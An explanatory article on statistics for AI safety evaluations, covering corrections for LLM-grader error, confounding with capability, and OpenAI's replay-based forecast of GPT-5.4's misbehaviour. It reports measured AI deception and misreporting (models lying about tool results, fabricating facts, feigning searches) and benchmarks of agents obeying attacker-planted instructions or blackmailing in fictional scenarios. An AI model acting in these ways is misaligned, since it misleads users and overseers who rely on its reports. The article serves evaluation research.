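$$p = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the grader would raise if every output were harmless. The denominator is zero when the grader flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, because its labels then contain no information about p.

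Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The observed rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The formula recovers the true rate exactly if the analyst has the right specificity, but small mistakes have large effects:

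| Specificity the analyst assumes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 1.56% |
| 0.980 (true value) | 1.00% |
| 0.975 | 0.43% |
| 0.970 | −0.14% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity more than halves the estimate. Sensitivity matters far less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.90, an error twenty times as large, would raise the corrected rate only to 1.13%. For rare harms, the most important thing to know about a grader is therefore how often it flags harmless outputs.

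Analysts usually estimate specificity from a sample that people have labelled, and the sample can be tiny. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the result of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. They estimated the test's specificity from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that person had tested negative, the estimate would have been about 5.7%.

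This method often produces impossible estimates below zero (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020, *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*), and analysts often replace them with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with a language-model classifier that had correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative cases, so any observed rate below 3.2% became zero. A safety team that followed the same rule could report no harm from a model that causes some.

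Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In tests on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues also checked whether using the human labels to estimate the failure rate directly would be more precise than using them to correct the grader. None of the seven graders they checked on those votes was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

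Direct labelling looks even better when harms are rare. In the 1% example, human labels on 1,000 randomly chosen outputs give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.51 percentage points, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of outputs. Simply counting the harmful outputs among those 1,000 would give a standard error of 0.31 points. A method called PPI++ adjusts that count with the grader's labels only as far as they help, which would lower the standard error to about 0.27 points.

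Having people check the flagged outputs would be more efficient. If they reviewed all 2,880 in the example, they would find the 900 harmful ones, and checking a random 1,000 of the unflagged outputs would give a rough estimate of how many harmful outputs the grader had missed. These 3,880 labels would bring the standard error down to about 0.1 points. Simple counting would need about 9,900 labels to do as well, and the correction formula would need about 26,000. The estimate of missed cases would be fragile, because typically only one of the 1,000 unflagged outputs would be harmful.

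The correction formula is attractive mainly because an analyst can reuse a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity for the next model without collecting new labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the next model has a very different failure rate, provided the grader is as good at recognising both harmful and harmless outputs as before.

### Graders that are better at grading some models than others

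A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between models, and correcting both models' scores with the same values can then make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how accurately two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one grader, Mistral Large, put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same sensitivity and specificity, Qwen's apparent lead grew to 33 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen also appeared to lead, by 21.8 points after correction.

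Both graders were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. This is differential error, meaning the chance of a grading mistake depends on which model wrote the answer. The correction made the resulting bias worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates when that number is small. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident but wrong result, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the 95% interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which uses human labels for each model's own answers, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

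Fiedler recommends reporting se + sp − 1 for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but the correction can also be wrong when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in se + sp − 1 was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead when the two models were practically tied.

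One cause of such differences is that a grader tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. Something similar could happen with safety labels if a new model writes in an unfamiliar style. Suppose two models both produce harmful outputs 1% of the time, but the second discusses the danger at length before declining, which lowers the grader's specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. The grader would flag 3.87% of the second model's outputs, and correcting this rate with the first model's specificity gives 2.1%, so the second model would look about twice as harmful as the first because of how it refuses.

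### Why an unreliable score understates the link to harm

An analyst may also want to use scores from many models to estimate how strongly a trait is related to later harm. Random error in the scores makes this relationship look weaker than it is. Write the score as X = T + E, as before, and suppose that harm follows

$$Y = \alpha + \beta T + \varepsilon$$

where ε is everything else that affects harm. The slope from a regression of Y on X is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of X. If E is unrelated to both T and ε, it adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance:

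$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \beta \times \text{reliability}$$

Models with extreme scores tend to have been lucky or unlucky on the test, so their traits, and the harm they cause, are less extreme than their scores. Suppose each percentage point of true compliance with harmful requests adds 10 incidents a year. The 100-request test from the first section had a reliability of 0.74 for a varied group of models, so regressing incidents on scores would give a slope of 7.4 incidents per point. Among very similar models, where its reliability was 0.31, the slope would be 3.1.

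This shrinkage is not a problem if the analyst only wants to forecast harm from the score of another model of the same kind on the same test. The new score will contain just as much random error, and the shrunken slope already accounts for it. Correction matters when the question is about the trait itself, or when the test or the mix of models changes.

Regression calibration, in its simplest form, divides the slope by the reliability. This requires knowing the variance of the error, from repeated measurements or an outside source. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, give a medical example with four blood pressure readings per woman, taken half an hour apart. A single reading had a reliability of 0.6. When the analysis used one reading per woman, a blood pressure 10 units higher was associated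 with 1.18 more units of creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. Regression calibration raised this estimate to 2.04. The 95% interval also widened, from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because correction removes bias without adding information.

Simulation-extrapolation estimates the same thing by adding extra random error to the scores and measuring how much the regression slope shrinks. The analyst typically adds error with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, rerunning the regression many times at each level. The analyst then fits a curve to the resulting slopes and extends it back to estimate the slope at zero error. This method also requires the error variance, but it works with almost any analysis that a computer can rerun, including ones with no simple correction formula.

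In the blood pressure example, simulation-extrapolation gave 1.67, noticeably less than 2.04, probably because the quadratic curve it fits rises too slowly towards zero error. With a reliability of 0.6 and a true slope of 1, the slopes at the five error levels are 0.60, 0.50, 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33. A quadratic curve fitted to them reaches only 0.85 at zero error, where the correct value is 1. Nab and Groenwold found the same tendency in simulations, where simulation-extrapolation had a median bias of −19% and regression calibration had one of 0.8%.

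Repeated measurements give the right error variance only if every source of error varies between them. If a tester grades the same outputs 50 times with the same instructions, the variation between runs leaves out the effects of the instructions' wording and the choice of grader and test prompts, so both methods would correct too little.

A second independent measurement avoids the need to know the error variance. If two scores are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with unrelated errors, then T is the only thing they share, and

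$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, X_1)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = \beta$$

Economists call X₂ an instrument. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, create one by splitting the original text at random and scoring each part separately. They reanalysed a study that had found that German parliamentary speeches drew fewer reactions when their language was more typical of women. For most outcomes, the estimated effect grew by 50% to 100%.

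Splitting the data removes only errors that differ between the parts. Canen and Enamorado treat a language model's average output as the quantity of interest, so any consistent bias in that output counts as part of the trait being measured. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because if one grader is consistently too strict with certain models, both halves' scores will have the same bias, and the method will treat it as a real difference between the models. Grading each half with a different language model helps only to the extent that the two graders make different mistakes. Using human labels for one half would be safer.

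### Errors that carry over into the outcome

Consistent bias is an even bigger problem when the same grader also labels the outcome. A developer might use the same language model to grade a pre-release test and to count harmful answers in conversations after release. If the grader is too strict with a particular model's style, that model will get a bad test score and a high count of harmful answers, even if it is no worse than the others. Bulbulia calls such errors correlated, because they have a shared cause.

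Suppose that the trait has no effect on what happens after release. Across models, the variance of the test score consists of 25 from the trait, 9 from the grader's consistent bias and 9 from random error. If the same bias affects the outcome equally, regressing the outcome on the score gives a slope of 9/43, or 0.21, instead of zero. Correcting for unreliability increases the error. Because the bias repeats every time, repeated grading would suggest a reliability of 34/43, or 0.79, and dividing the slope by that raises it to 0.26.

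There is some evidence that such shared errors occur. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings of samples of that behaviour. Ratings by language models agreed with the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. Someone with only the automated ratings could have taken this agreement as proof that the self-descriptions were accurate. A developer can reduce this danger by measuring the outcome another way, such as with human labels or confirmed financial losses.

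Random error in the test can also affect the outcome, because developers respond to the score they see. A model that scores badly through bad luck may get stronger safeguards and then cause less harm. In the earlier example, each point of true compliance added 10 incidents and the test had a reliability of 0.74. Suppose that each point of the score also leads to safeguards that prevent 4 incidents. A real increase of one point would then add 6 incidents. The regression slope would be 10 × 0.74 − 4 = 3.4, and dividing it by the reliability would give 4.6, which is still below 6.

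The same analysis can correct for measurement error and adjust for confounding. *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (Richardson, Blette and colleagues, 2025) combines a correction for random error with inverse probability weighting and with the g-formula, which here averages predicted outcomes as if everyone had the same exposure. The method requires a known error variance and assumes that the error is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails when a developer adds safeguards because of a bad score.

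## Separating safety from general capability when both are measured imperfectly

Capability is an obvious confounder when an analyst uses safety scores to explain harm. A model with more knowledge and better reasoning may pass a safety test partly because it understands the questions better. Its capability also affects harm in other ways, since it may make fewer careless mistakes but give a fraudster more useful help. Analysts usually deal with this by adding a capability score to the regression, in effect comparing equally capable models. But capability scores also contain error, so this adjustment removes only part of the confounding.

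### How closely safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score, which they correlated with its results on a range of safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, but the correlations varied widely:

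| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | It answers correctly when the text settles the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
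| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The choice of formula can affect how closely a safety measure appears to track general capability. Ren and colleagues used two common formulas to measure how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on the same questions. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the other formula, which removes that component, had a correlation of only 0.20.

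A safety benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it is really a capability test, or because more capable models really are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues allow for the second explanation and argue that, where it holds, safety researchers should work on something else, since the problem will shrink anyway as models improve. That is a sensible way to set research priorities, but a score that tracks capability can still be useful for forecasting because it can predict harm well. It is harder to estimate how much the safety score adds to a forecast that already accounts for capability.

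Later studies also report mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to behave unsafely when they act as agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular capability rating.

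### Four agent-safety benchmarks on the same models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations, on four benchmarks:

- *R-Judge* asks the model to label stored records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
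- *InjecAgent* and *AgentDojo* test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads.
- *AgentHarm* asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps.

Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main results come from the other three benchmarks. To measure capability, Wang and colleagues averaged the models' standardised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All their correlations are rank correlations.

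The three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it called 96% of them unsafe. R-Judge's headline measure, an F1 score, hardly penalises this. It combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

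Across 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. There had seemed to be a trade-off among the first seven models, where the correlation was −0.64. But when Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The result for 18 models is also fragile, since leaving out a single developer could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

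They then compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to three published jailbreak templates. The last three columns show correlations after adjustment for capability:

| Outside measure | Capability alone | R-Judge (harmless records) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
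| Task success | +0.60 | −0.09 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.72 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three measures is deployment harm. Nobody lost money or got hurt in these tests, and a model that resists three well-known jailbreaks may still fail against a new one.

After the adjustment, no safety score had a detectable correlation with task success, but one could easily exist. With 18 models, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.62 or more. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability would take about 85 unrelated models.

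Wang and colleagues' clearest result is a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers. It is also the least surprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which could favour incompetent models, but using a refusal rate instead lowered the correlation only to 0.67. Missing data are a bigger worry, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored 0.90.

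### Why adjustment leaves confounding behind

Suppose a safety score is useless, in the sense that harm depends only on capability. The safety score's slope would be zero if the analyst could adjust for true capability, but it is nonzero when the analyst adjusts for an imperfect measure of capability.

Let C be true capability, S the safety score and M the measured capability, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Harm is Y = βC plus unrelated noise. C and S have a correlation of ρ, and M has reliability λ, so

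$$M = \sqrt{\lambda}\,C + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

where the error e is unrelated to everything else. The three covariances that the regression uses are then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) = \beta\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Y,M) = \beta\sqrt{\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(M,S) = \rho\sqrt{\lambda}$$

In a regression of Y on S and M, the slope of S is

$$b_S = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,M)\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,S)}{1 - \mathrm{Cov}(M,S)^2} = \frac{\beta\rho - \beta\lambda\rho}{1 - \lambda\rho^2} = \frac{\beta\rho(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

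With ρ = λ = 0.7, this is 0.21β / 0.657, or about 0.32β. The slope without any adjustment would be 0.70β, so adjusting for a fairly reliable capability score removes only a little over half of the confounding. The table shows the slope that remains, as a multiple of β:

| Reliability of the capability measure | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
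| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Adjusting for capability therefore works worst for safety benchmarks that track capability closely, which are the ones that need it most. If capability reduces harm, a high score on such a benchmark will look protective even if the score adds no information about harm beyond capability. If capability increases harm, the same score will look dangerous. Testing more models doesn't remove this bias. Unlike the slope shrinkage in the previous section, this bias is a false link between the safety score and harm, created by error in measuring capability.

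The psychometrician Frederic Lord analysed the problem in a 1960 paper on adjusting for a "fallible" control variable. It has since come up repeatedly in research on causal inference. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (Nguyen and Stuart, 2019) cites 2010 work by Judea Pearl and 2011 work by Peter Steiner, Thomas Cook and William Shadish, among others.

Wang and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA by splitting each test's questions in half at random and comparing the halves. These reliabilities describe how well the questions measure the kind of knowledge that exams test. The λ in the formula is the squared correlation between the measure and the capability that actually drives the outcome, which for an agent probably includes planning and using tools, and neither exam covers those. If λ were 0.97 and ρ were 0.7, a useless safety score would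 keep a slope of only 0.04β. However, the capability measure correlated 0.60 with task success. If task success were a perfect measure of skill as an agent, λ would be 0.36, and with the same ρ the useless score would keep a slope of 0.54β. That λ is probably too low, because the task-success score comes from a single run of 40 tasks and is noisy itself, but the right value could still be far below 0.97.

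The link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is less exposed to this problem. Capability alone could produce their correlation of 0.72 only if true capability had a correlation of at least 0.72 with jailbreak resistance. Measured capability had a correlation of 0.08 with jailbreak resistance, so its correlation with true capability could then be at most about 0.11, which would make it barely a measure of capability. Sampling error weakens this argument somewhat. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 41 models, the 0.08 rose to 0.34. This raises the limit from 0.11 to 0.47, which would still make measured capability a poor measure.

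### Using a known reliability or several measures

An analyst who knows λ can easily correct the estimate by replacing the two terms that involve M with the values they would have had without error. In the example, this reduces the slope of the useless score to exactly zero. But the right λ is hard to choose. An analyst who used the reliability of 0.97 from splitting the questions, when the relevant value was 0.7, would get a slope of 0.30β, hardly better than the 0.32β without correction.

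Averaging several capability measures also helps, provided their errors are uncorrelated. The average of four measures, each with a reliability of 0.7, has a reliability of 0.90, which reduces the slope of the useless score from 0.32β to 0.12β. Correlated errors undo much of this gain. If all four tests are multiple-choice exams, a model that is good at exam technique will score higher than its capability warrants on all of them, and averaging will not remove the error. This concern is realistic because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

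Hong, Aaby and colleagues (2017) studied the related case of two different confounders, both measured with error, in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates*. They simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. The bias was smaller when the true confounders were strongly correlated, because each measure then carried information about the other confounder. The bias was larger when the measurement errors were correlated.

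### Building the error into the adjustment

Other remedies come from studies of decisions with two options, such as whether to add a filter to a model. Many of these studies use propensity scores. A case's propensity score is its probability of receiving a given decision, calculated from its measured characteristics. The analyst compares cases with similar scores, or weights each case by one over the probability of the decision it received, so that the groups receiving each decision become alike in those characteristics.

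When the characteristic is a latent trait, researchers often use a factor score, which is the best guess of the trait from the test answers. This doesn't solve the problem, because the score contains the same errors as the answers. Suppose developers tend to filter their more capable models, so that capability averages 1 among filtered models and 0 among unfiltered models, and the test has a reliability of 0.7 within each group. If a filtered model scores 0.5, it is below its group's average, probably in part through bad luck, so the best guess of its capability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. For an unfiltered model with the same score, the best guess is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. An ordinary factor score would be the same for both models.

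Nguyen and Stuart propose an "inclusive" factor score, which also uses the decision and the other measured confounders. It would give these models 0.65 and 0.35. They prove that groups balanced on this score have the same average true capability. Balancing on it gives an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect if harm rises linearly with capability and the other confounders don't change that slope. If harm rises steeply only among the most capable models, some bias can remain, because two groups with the same average may contain different numbers of very capable models. In its basic form, the method also assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the decision and to harm after accounting for the relevant traits.

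That assumption fails when a developer acts on the test score itself, but ordinary adjustment can then work. Hong and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses test scores to decide which pupils join a programme. Because the teacher responds to the score, including its errors, adjusting for the score removes the confounding. The same would be true if a developer chose filters using only a published capability score. If the developer also acts on private impressions of what the model can do, the choice depends partly on true capability, and adjusting for the score no longer removes all the confounding.

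In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) jointly estimate three relationships in a single Bayesian model: how the trait produces test answers, how it affects the decision, and how the trait and the decision affect the outcome. They model the answers with item response theory, which gives each question its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The model does not reduce anyone's trait to a single estimate, so uncertainty about the trait carries through to the final result.

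Perrett and Kanopka simulated 1,000 people who each answered a 100-question test, with a true effect of 0.2. Adjusting for the total score, for an item response score or for all 100 answers separately left a bias of about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations of the outcome, which is more than a third of the true effect. Weighting by propensity scores did worse. The joint model was unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

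Perrett and Kanopka also tested the joint model on real data from an experiment that randomly assigned people to mathematics or vocabulary training after asking which they preferred. Keeping only the people whose assignment matched their preference mimics a study in which people chose their own training, and the full experiment provides a benchmark for the estimates. In the full experiment, the estimated effect of mathematics training on a later test was 0.76. The joint model estimated 0.73, while conventional methods gave estimates between 0.99 and 1.24. This is encouraging, but a single dataset can't show that the joint model will usually come so close. The method also assumes that the analyst has included every other confounder and knows the shape of each relationship. Perrett and Kanopka assumed linear relationships, and acknowledge that missing a curve or an interaction would bias the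 result.

### Latent-variable models of benchmark scores

To apply these methods to AI models, an analyst needs to know which traits the benchmarks measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the traits behind eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models with complete results. A single trait fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation between models. Three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Adding up all eight scores and adjusting the total for capability would therefore mix traits that may affect harm quite differently.

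Estimates like these are unstable even with far more than 20 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 models into random halves and used the first half to pick the 25 questions that best separated models on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In the second half, those questions kept on average only 28% of their estimated power to separate models. Prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

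Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a "structured capabilities model" for measuring capability. Earlier factor models of benchmark scores typically found one dominant trait that was closely related to a language model's size (its number of parameters). Kearns treats size as a separate variable that influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the benchmark scores, and allows for error in each score. He fitted this structured model to 4,395 open models' results on 19 reasoning tasks. Its two largest capabilities accounted for 41% and 36% of the variation that the tasks shared, whereas one trait accounted for 72% in an ordinary factor model.

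Kearns says that including size revealed the dominant trait to be an illusion. His own results suggest another explanation, because a version without size gave nearly the same split (41% and 37%) once he transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship. The structured model also predicted held-out tasks better on average than a rival method, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. He makes no causal claims and used no safety benchmarks.

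Model size could still be useful as a second measure of capability, since it doesn't share the measurement errors in exam scores. This only works if size is related to harm solely through capability, which is doubtful if the developers who can afford the largest models also spend the most on safety training. Many companies also don't publish the sizes of their models.

About 20 related models are too few for any of these latent-variable methods. The simulations that validated the methods used 1,000 observations, while Wang and colleagues had 18 models with results on all three main benchmarks. They looked for common components in five of their scores, but none passed the standard comparison with random data, and they make no claim about latent traits. Their models are also less informative than 18 unrelated ones would be, because models from one developer share training data and methods.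 In their expanded set, more capable models were better at avoiding blackmail and leaks among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but worse among Qwen's and Mistral's, though each comparison involved only four to eight models.

Even with so few models, an analyst can test how much the answer depends on the assumed reliability. In the example with ρ = λ = 0.7, the corrected slope of the useless safety score is 0.21β at an assumed reliability of 0.85, zero at the true value of 0.7, and −0.27β at 0.6. An analyst who can't rule out any of these reliabilities can't tell whether a higher safety score goes with more or less harm among equally capable models.

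## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI can avoid part of this problem because it has records of what people ask its models. If it can put a new model into old conversations and count the cases of misbehaviour, it doesn't need to work out how safety and capability combine to produce them. Marcus Williams and ten colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in March 2026.

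### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues start with real conversations between users and the previous model. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions) checks only that reply for each category of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category. The researchers freeze the forecasts before the release, then run the same grader on real conversations with the new model afterwards.

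Here r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves in conversations taken from model Y's deployment, and r(X) is X's rate in its own deployment. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the previous model was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI used r(5.4 → 5.2) to forecast r(5.4).

Both models answer the same messages, so differences between their users can't explain differences between their replies. This avoids the confounding in the earlier router example, where the large model received the harder queries. However, people may ask for different things once they have the new model, and the old conversations can't show this change.

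The study covers 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest are kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026.

The forecasts cover flagged replies, not harm, and nobody followed up on what users did with the replies. Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API. A fraudster might well prefer one of those routes. The same grader labels the replies before and after release, so its consistent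 mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

The method also simulates only one reply at a time. The replayed conversations often have several turns, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model slowly encourages a user's delusion over ten replies, the simulation will miss most of that. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests should examine how models behave as a conversation develops. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

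### A rival forecast based on evaluation scores

Williams and colleagues judged the simulation by comparing it with two simpler forecasts. The no-change forecast is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The score-based forecast uses scores from OpenAI's system cards on Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This forecast exists for nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content.

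Challenging Prompts scores are not estimates of how often a model misbehaves in use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues therefore used past models to convert scores into rates. For each category c, they fitted a line

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c$$

where x is a model's failure rate on the benchmark and q is its rate of misbehaviour in real use. The fit used three models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Putting GPT-5.4's score into the line gives its forecast.

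A line has two parameters, so fitting one to three models leaves almost no data to check the fit. The regression also treats the evaluation score as exact, although it is measured with error. For non-violent wrongdoing, the three older models failed on 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the prompts, and in real use they misbehaved in 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 of every 100,000 replies. On logarithmic scales, the slope through those points is about 0.8. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to the count, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, about 16 times the forecast.

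The drop to zero may be partly due to a change in measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4's card, lists a failure rate of 0.7% for GPT-5.2 in what appears to be the same category, but the regression used 7.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores across cards because the company's graders, datasets and policies change. An analyst who regresses harm on published scores could easily mistake such a change for an improvement in the model.

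The extremism results show a different weakness of the benchmark. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so their scores could not predict the changes in the real rate, which was 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5, 2.0 and 0.8 for the next two models, and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives nine of the 20 categories, as flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Score-based forecast | Simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
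|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

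Lies about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. For disallowed content, the forecasts were too low in eight of the eleven categories.

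Williams and colleagues also tested whether each forecast correctly predicted the direction of change. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), they found 13 cases where the real rate in a category covered by Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the benchmark in 7 (54%). Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism, where its score never changed and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from retrospective analyses.

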